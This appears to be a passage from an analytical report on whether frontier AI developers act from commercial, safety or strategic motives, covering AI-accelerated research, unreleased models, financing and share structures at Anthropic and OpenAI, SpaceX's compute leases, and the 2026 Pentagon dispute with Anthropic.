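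The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

OpenAI's figures also support this. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist published data on pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a model that has finished the first stage of training predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

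AI assistance is only one possible cause of the bend in the curve. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the bend is a measurement error, which he doubts but does not rule out. He also notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from later training, which loss does not capture. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

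Each of these analyses is about how fast one company is improving. Whether its lead grows depends on what happens to its competitors at the same time. Suppose that two developers have the same chips and methods, and that each one's speed depends only on how good its AI already is. The follower then repeats the leader's progress a few months later, and stays the same number of months behind however fast both of them go. But the gap in capability widens, because

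gap ≈ lag in months × progress per month

A lead could become far more valuable without getting any longer if progress speeds up. When progress is one level a month, a developer four months behind is four levels behind. At four levels a month, the same lag is a gap of sixteen levels, slightly more than the fifteen at which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought a developer might be able to dominate a rival.

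That requires progress to keep accelerating, so better AI researchers must find improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find. A shortage of chips for experiments could prevent this, as Tadepalli's formula implies. Davidson (2026) examines a related problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Some new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, so part of the apparent improvement in software comes from using more chips. AI researchers without additional chips would then achieve less than past trends suggest. Davidson thinks the effect is small, but his estimate relies on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

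The leader also has to keep its best research AI to itself. If it sells that AI, competitors' researchers get the same help at once, and the leader loses much of the benefit of having built it first. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models that are very good at programming, so they have presumably been speeding up each other's customers and competitors as well as themselves.

Finally, a lead lasts only if the leader's discoveries don't spread and competitors can't make up for them with more compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 calculations to train, often far less. This suggests that Anthropic's position depends more on know-how than on enormous individual training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining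 progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true at the frontier, secrecy about data matters more than secrecy about design, but distillation lets a competitor obtain some of that data by asking the leader's model questions.

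### Models kept in-house or shared with a few

The history of loss that Anthropic published on December 4 ends with internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had not publicly released any of them, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's record also includes an unreleased model.

Firms have an ordinary commercial reason to hold unreleased models. Each release has fixed costs for testing and for setting up the service, and Zhang and colleagues show that a firm seeking only profit would therefore save up small improvements until they were worth a new version. But in their economic model, rivals' progress reduces what a version can earn whether or not it is on sale, so a finished model held back for twelve weeks loses about half the share it would have had.

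If Anthropic had kept a finished and saleable model for its own researchers that long, it would be good evidence of a strategic motive, but the dates alone do not show that it did. The August model may have been a step towards the November one, too expensive to run for customers when chips were scarce, or still in safety testing. The internal models still matter for judging who is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed.

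Limiting a model to chosen partners is sometimes better evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems first. A company that cared mainly about its lead would be unlikely to give its strongest model to Google before almost anyone else, so this favours the safety explanation. Google is also a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, which weakens the point a little. The restriction had other advantages for Anthropic, since a small number of known users need less compute and offer few opportunities for distillation. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-5.6, made at the government's request, is much weaker evidence.

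### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf made a coding tool that relied heavily on Claude, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to reserve it for customers it could work with for a long time.

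Later events suggest that Windsurf's prospective owner mattered more than the compute shortage. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought most of what remained of Windsurf and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. Anthropic's compute problems had not ended in six weeks, and Cognition competed with Anthropic's own coding product just as Windsurf had. The best explanation for the reversal is that OpenAI was no longer going to own Windsurf. Safety does not explain it, since the models were already on general sale.

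That makes Windsurf a fairly clear case of Anthropic putting its lead ahead of a sale, by refusing a customer because the customer was connected with a rival. Anthropic probably lost little revenue, since it could sell the same scarce capacity to somebody else and Windsurf's users could still reach Claude with accounts of their own. It also had a commercial reason to refuse, because OpenAI could have used what it learned from Windsurf's traffic to improve its competing coding products.

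### Meta's move to closed models

For several years, Meta was the most prominent American developer to give its models away. In a 2024 letter defending the policy, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that AI was so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage. The second argument fits the later evidence on depreciation well, because a company loses little by giving away a model that will soon be worth much less.

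By 2025 he was writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's service, without open weights.

The commercial explanation is the strongest because Meta now expects revenue from agents and from sales to companies, and it cannot charge much for a model that customers can run themselves. A desire to keep competitors from building on Meta's work would also explain the move away from open release, and the two motives are hard to separate because Meta needs customers to depend on it either way. The safety explanation would be more convincing if Meta had published test results showing that Muse Spark was too dangerous to release openly while less capable models were not. Other developers were releasing open-weight models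 only a few months behind the frontier, so Meta's decision did little to keep similar capabilities from becoming widely available.

### What developers publish

In 2017, Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and competitors built their businesses on it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had since made publication much harder. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication, and researchers needed approval from more people. According to the newspaper's sources, managers had also blocked a paper that would have made Google's Gemini models look worse than competing ones.

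Blocking an unflattering paper protects sales and reputation. It does nothing for safety, and may reduce it if the paper reveals a weakness. The six-month delay is harder to interpret. It is roughly as long as the open-weight lag, and long enough for a frontier model built on the new idea to gain most of the market share it will ever have. A company that wanted only profit could choose the same delay, but one seeking a permanent lead would probably not publish strategic work at all. DeepMind still publishes much other research, which also helps it recruit.

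Anthropic let METR study its most sensitive data, then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It could have done this to guard its lead or to avoid speeding up the race. Its decision to allow the study is easier to explain by safety than by strategy, because letting outsiders in risked a leak and brought no technical advantage.

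OpenAI's publication of its loss record is a clearer concession. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wrote that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed common limits on loss, which developers would not cross until they could monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve twelve days later. Each company gave competitors some useful information, but not much, because a curve shows how far a developer has got but not how it got there. The proposed limit could also favour some competitors over others. It would stop whoever is ahead in pretraining first, while a developer that is better at reinforcement learning could keep improving its models without crossing the limit.

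## Who supplies the money, and who controls what it buys?

Much of the outside money for frontier AI comes from companies that sell chips and computing to the developers they fund, and some of these investors also build rival models. Most have accepted non-voting shares. Control has stayed largely with founders and, at Anthropic and OpenAI, with bodies with a duty to a stated mission.

### What each investor gets

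The large technology companies pay for most of their AI spending out of older businesses, while the independent laboratories depend more on outside investors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and that Google put in about $23 billion before the public offering. In return, both get shares, a very large customer for their data centres, and a product to resell. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee. Microsoft got the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products, which is more valuable than what Amazon and Google got from Anthropic.

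Chip companies mainly want to sell chips. Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC alongside its public offering (Anthropic, 2026). Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. It does best when several well-funded developers compete for its chips, because a single dominant developer could dictate prices. Its investments are therefore not evidence that it expects any particular developer to dominate.

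Government-owned funds want financial returns, and sometimes also local data centres or influence. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has backed OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI announced a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. But in July 2025 WIRED reported that Dario Amodei had told his staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He still opposed building large training clusters there, and he expected the prospect of further investment to give the funds some soft power.

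This is one of the better examples of a choice that required a sacrifice. Amodei disliked the source of the money but took it to keep Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, and he did not mention unmet customer demand. That makes the choice harder to explain by sales alone. It fits a strategic motive, but it also fits a safety motive, because Anthropic says it needs to be at the frontier to make AI safer.

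Venture funds want their shares to rise in value, and they spread their money across many companies. In *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, Garfinkle (2026) counts at least 100 venture funds among Anthropic's investors, none of which seems to own more than 5 percent. Some, such as Sequoia Capital, have backed more than one leading developer, although OpenAI reportedly asked investors in its 2024 funding round not to fund rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. An investor with shares in several rivals cares more about the whole industry's profits than about which developer comes first.

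Public shareholders now also fund Anthropic. Its public offering raised $91.6 billion before fees, including the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to sell. The new shareholders have a claim on Anthropic's future profits but almost no say in how it earns them.

### How money returns to the investor

Critics call some of these deals circular because the investor's money comes back to it as revenue. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic go as follows:

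1. From 2023 Amazon bought notes that convert into Anthropic shares, at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year. The public paid $83.
2. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, with money from customers and from investors, including Amazon. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion there between May 2026 and April 2036.
3. Amazon counts the rent as AWS revenue as it delivers the service. It reports the rest of the contract as backlog, which helps it justify more data centres to its own shareholders.
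4. Businesses buy Claude through AWS, and Amazon keeps its fee.
5. As Anthropic grows, new investors pay more for its shares and Amazon raises the value of its own holding in its accounts. Lichtenberg puts its gains on stakes in private companies at $62.9 billion for January to September 2026, chiefly from Anthropic.

If Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends all of it on AWS, Amazon's revenue rises by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the computing costs Amazon $6 billion to provide, Amazon has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $6 billion. A cloud company can therefore pay more for a developer's shares than an ordinary fund can, even if it has no interest in controlling AI.

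In the early years, such revenue was weak evidence of demand. Customers paid Anthropic about $427 million in 2023 and 2024 together, while Amazon alone agreed to invest $8 billion, so investors were covering most of the computing bill. That had changed by 2026. Mowshowitz notes from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Over its whole life it had therefore used up only about $10 billion of investors' money, less than a quarter of what Amazon and Google had put in, and customers' payments must have covered most of the rest of its costs.

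This test is rough because some large bills are not yet due and some customers are also investors. Anthropic says in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. It is hard to tell how much of its revenue comes from their own use of Claude.

Amazon's $18 billion is only about 16 percent of what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS, so at least $92 billion has to come from other sources. The contract is good evidence that Amazon and Anthropic both expect strong demand, but not that demand will be strong. Amazon's paper gains are weaker evidence, since they depend on what other investors believe. If demand disappointed, Amazon could lose a customer and see its shares fall at the same time. PitchBook (2026) points out that Anthropic, in turn, would lose both revenue and capital if Amazon or Google pulled back.

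Broadcom's deal is more purely circular because no cash changes hands. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic as rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. At that rate, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. This is ordinary supplier credit on a very large scale. Broadcom provides the chips now and depends on Anthropic's future customers for its money.

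The terms can also change what a developer does. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends partly on how much capacity Anthropic takes. A company that kept its best models from customers to protect its lead could miss such targets and lose the money. The terms Anthropic has agreed to therefore push it towards selling AI, whatever its founders want AI for.

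Outsiders cannot easily add up all these deals. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, worry less about false demand than about concentration. They think circular financing may strengthen the few companies that already dominate chips and models, until one becomes so big that the government cannot let it fail.

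### Why Google supplies Anthropic

Google sells compute to Anthropic while competing with it through Gemini. This would be strange if Google's leaders thought the first company to build AGI would gain lasting power over the others, especially when compute is so scarce that Anthropic pays a premium for some of it.

Google has no obvious surplus of computing capacity. According to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, Google was turning cloud customers away in July 2026 and rents about $800 million of computing a month from SpaceX. Supplying a chip to Anthropic, rather than renting it to a bank, strengthens a close competitor.

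The money is a better explanation for why Google rents computing to Anthropic. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and few other customers could promise as much for as long. But the money doesn't explain why Google also bought shares in Anthropic, since it could have rented out the computing without buying them.

Google's shares in Anthropic make sense as a hedge. Suppose the two companies are competing for a commercial prize worth $900 billion. If Anthropic wins, Google's 13.4 percent stake is worth about $121 billion of it. Winning would then leave Google $779 billion better off than losing to Anthropic, rather than $900 billion, so Google has a little less reason to race. The hedge works only if the prize is money, because a shareholder without votes would get no control over the most powerful AI.

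Google may have some influence in other ways. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners can see its pricing and commercial terms, and might prioritize their own computing needs, or those of other developers they have invested in, over Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create deep conflicts of interest. But Anthropic also buys computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, partly because no single supplier can meet its needs, and this limits what Google can demand.

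Google could still have a strategic reason to sell compute to Anthropic. If it refused, Anthropic would give more business to Amazon, and Google might prefer a strong Anthropic to a market that OpenAI dominated. But in a shortage, refusing would probably have slowed Anthropic down, at least for a while. Google chose the rental income and the shares instead, so it seems to think that keeping its lead over Anthropic isn't worth giving up sales on that scale, although it does protect the compute for its own models.

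### Why SpaceX leases its data centres

In its first agreement with SpaceX, in May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for the use of about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, reports that later amendments raised the payment to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

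SpaceX said in its prospectus that its deal with Anthropic let it earn money from idle capacity, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) offers some support for this, citing a Bloomberg report that SpaceX's engineers could not make one of the data centres, Colossus 1, work well for Grok. The site had an ageing network and several generations of chips, and its connections to two other campuses more than ten miles away were too slow. SpaceX could therefore rent it out in May without giving up much of its own progress.

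Spare capacity explains the later expansion less well. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November Musk was warning engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting chips, and had sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. By then SpaceX's own researchers were evidently competing with Anthropic and Google for the same chips. Faisal reports that Musk told staff to care more about how much money each chip earned than about benchmark scores. Renting to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

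The motive looks commercial, and the timing supports this, since SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public when it signed the first deal. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks three factors probably all played a part: SpaceX's wish to improve its accounts before the sale, a real shortage of compute, and SpaceX's skill at building data centres.

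The lease's short term suggests that Musk had not given up on leading, since a company that hoped to return to the race would want the option to take its compute back. He wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX told regulators that it could use the capacity for its own models if the agreement ended. In November, when reports suggested that Anthropic might leave after mid-2027, he replied that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

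SpaceX also used the exit clause to argue that it did not depend on Anthropic and so need not publish the contracts. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could cancel in a shortage and offer the same capacity at two or three times the price, which he called a kingmaking move. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) quotes Musk's answer that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap. In later amendments, SpaceX agreed to postpone the first date on which it could take the chips back in exchange for more rent.

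Musk may believe that capability is decisive and still have concluded that SpaceX cannot win at present. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) gives the new name as "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", which sounds more like a reproach than a business plan. A firm does better to spend less on a contest when each extra dollar adds little to its chance of winning. SpaceX may also use the rent to build more data centres and try again later. The lease is therefore better evidence of SpaceX's position in 2026 than of what Musk would do with a lead.

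### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes in detail. They separate money from control almost completely:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% together | Yes |
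| F (one share) | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust has real power on paper because it elects directors to a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the trust exists to help balance the company's commercial goals with its public purpose. The founders elect the remaining directors and decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on, although 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts their share of the equity at only 12.6 percent.

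However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees lose their special votes if they join a competitor. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, though they may be excellent trustees.

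The founders probably wanted more than personal power, given how they designed their share. It pays nothing, so they can give away their wealth and keep the vote. If most of them cannot agree how to cast that vote, it follows the split among public shareholders. The share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. These limits fit a group that wants to guard a mission it believes in and trusts itself more than anyone else to do so. The arrangement still protects the founders' power, because no outsider can remove them against the combined wishes of founders and staff.

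It is also not clear that keeping control made capital more expensive. Under the strategic reading, a developer will pay more for capital that leaves it in control, but Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day. Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. If investors give up control without demanding better terms, keeping it costs a developer nothing.

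The non-voting shares are weak evidence of Amazon's and Google's motives for a similar reason. Buyers who thought AI would decide who holds power ought to have insisted on votes. Amazon also declined to waive a limit on converting its notes into shares, although converting more could have raised its stake to nearly 24 percent. This suggests that Amazon wanted profits and cloud sales. But large voting stakes would have attracted more attention from competition authorities, and Anthropic might not have sold them, so Amazon and Google may have taken the most they could get.

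### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft

A nonprofit formally controls OpenAI. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, although it owned only about 26 percent of the equity at the time. Microsoft owned about 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Because the attorneys general required this commitment, it is better evidence of their priorities than of OpenAI's.

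OpenAI's nonprofit previously had complete legal control of the company, but its board still could not remove Altman against the staff's wishes. After the board dismissed him in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days he was back as chief executive with a mostly new board. Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty if it tried to remove founders whom the staff supported.

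The 2025 agreement with Microsoft shows what OpenAI was willing to trade for money. Under their earlier terms, Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. To raise money on the scale it wanted, OpenAI had to restructure, which required Microsoft's consent. The new agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and required a panel of independent experts to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts and became free to pursue AGI by itself.

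A company that wanted above all to control AGI would have considered this a very bad deal, because it gave a potential rival access to the most valuable thing OpenAI might ever build. OpenAI accepted it to raise capital, much as a commercial company would. The money could also help OpenAI reach AGI first, but it would then have to share the result.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models intended only for internal use, would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore traded away models that rivals would soon match but protected the assets most likely to preserve a lead, which would be harder to copy. Any business would want to protect its methods, but the limit on internal models is notable because those models would speed up OpenAI's own research.

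### Spending against shareholders' wishes

The founders of Meta and Alphabet control their companies through special shares that are not tied to a mission. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes with roughly 13 percent of its equity. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had just over half of the votes at Alphabet. No trust or nonprofit elects directors at either company, so the special shares protect the founders' freedom to pursue whatever they think best, whether or not it serves a public purpose.

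Zuckerberg has used that freedom to keep funding Meta's virtual-reality division, which lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had collapsed, the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter asking the company to cut this spending to $5 billion a year. Under pressure, Meta soon laid off 11,000 people and became more careful about costs elsewhere, but shareholders could not stop the project Zuckerberg cared about most, which went on losing well over $10 billion a year.

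Zuckerberg's voting control makes it easier to believe that Meta could build AI for reasons its shareholders do not share. Of the large companies, Meta also has the AI spending that is hardest to explain by present sales. But founder control is not necessary for investment on this scale, since Amazon and Microsoft, where each share has one vote, are also spending heavily, and Amazon is spending the most of all. The effect of founder control would be easier to see in a slump, when directors at Amazon and Microsoft would have to worry about losing their seats and Zuckerberg would not.

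Special shares protect managers only from existing shareholders. Managers cannot use them to make anyone buy new shares, lend money or deliver chips on credit. Alphabet had to sell shares and notes in the third quarter of 2026 even though its founders control it. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees from its public offering and private placement, enough to cover about 20 months of its compute commitments at the first year's rate. If revenue from customers does not cover the rest, Anthropic will have to go back to investors, who may ask for votes, or to suppliers, who may ask for what Microsoft got from OpenAI.

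## How do governments change what developers build and spend?

A government that treats AI as strategic wants its country to be ahead of others, while a company that does so wants to be ahead of every rival, including those in the same country. Both may want more data centres in America and fewer advanced chips in China, so they often support the same policies. They are more likely to disagree about who may use the best models, and for what. A military also prefers several suppliers, while each supplier would rather be the only one. The Pentagon wrote in June 2026 that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026).

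Governments' enthusiasm for AI is therefore poor evidence of developers' motives. A state can also treat a company's model as strategic against the company's wishes, as American officials did to Anthropic twice in 2026. Ding and Dafoe's theory suggests that states should pay for strategic technology that companies neglect. But the American government pays for very little frontier AI and influences developers mostly through taxes, permits, export rules and threats.

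### Small contracts and larger favours

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) compared the $200 million with Anthropic's annual revenue, which was then $14 billion. Spread over two years, the agreement was worth at most 0.7 percent of that revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic earned $17.0 billion, the share would have been about 0.15 percent.

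Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1 for the first year, and xAI soon undercut them at 42 cents. At those prices, the developers must have wanted something other than immediate revenue, such as habitual users, a good reference for other customers, or goodwill in Washington.

Tax law is worth far more to the largest spenders. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. At a 21 percent tax rate, that saves $21 immediately on a $100 server. Spreading the deduction equally over five years would also save $21, but at a 10 percent discount rate those savings would be worth only about $16 today, so the immediate deduction makes the server about 5 percent cheaper. If $400 billion of equipment qualified in a year,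 the benefit would be about $20 billion, a hundred times the ceiling on Anthropic's agreement. A company needs taxable profits to use the deduction immediately, so it helps Amazon and Alphabet much more than OpenAI, which benefits mainly if its landlords charge less.

Permits and energy policy mostly affect when and where companies build. An executive order in July 2025 sped up federal permits for data centres needing more than 100 megawatts and offered them federal land. This helps when construction delays hold back spending, as they did at Microsoft in 2026. But local authorities and utilities control most zoning and grid connections, which limits the federal government's influence.

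The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls limit what Chinese developers can build and, when chips are scarce, leave more of them for American developers. But the government has not always put the national lead first. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. The government's share of the revenue suggests that it also had a financial motive.

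### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts in detail what followed. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and could not enforce the limits technically. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at first, and it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force.

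In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

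Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security, labeling it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or treat it as essential, using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

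Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation is dated March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

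By then Anthropic had much more at stake than its contract. More than a hundred business customers had told it they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the Pentagon agreement. Michael said the measure was "not meant to be punitive", according to Circlo, and that the government accounted for only a "tiny fraction" of Anthropic's revenue. He argued that the policy preferences Anthropic trains into Claude could "pollute the supply chain" if contractors used it to design weapons or body armour.

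OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted the lawful-use wording and said that other contract terms and its own technical safeguards would prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater". Altman later admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording about domestic surveillance. OpenAI had gained a customer at a rival's expense and accepted less say over what that customer did. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

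Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the government had relied on two laws. One allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might use it to sabotage a national security system. The other, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails.

In the case about the first law, a judge in California suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into Claude. Anthropic can't alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. The judge also thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic.

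The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, ruling two to one on September 25 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude regardless of Anthropic's intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears near words such as "sabotage", she thought it required deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

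On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November. While it is pending, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

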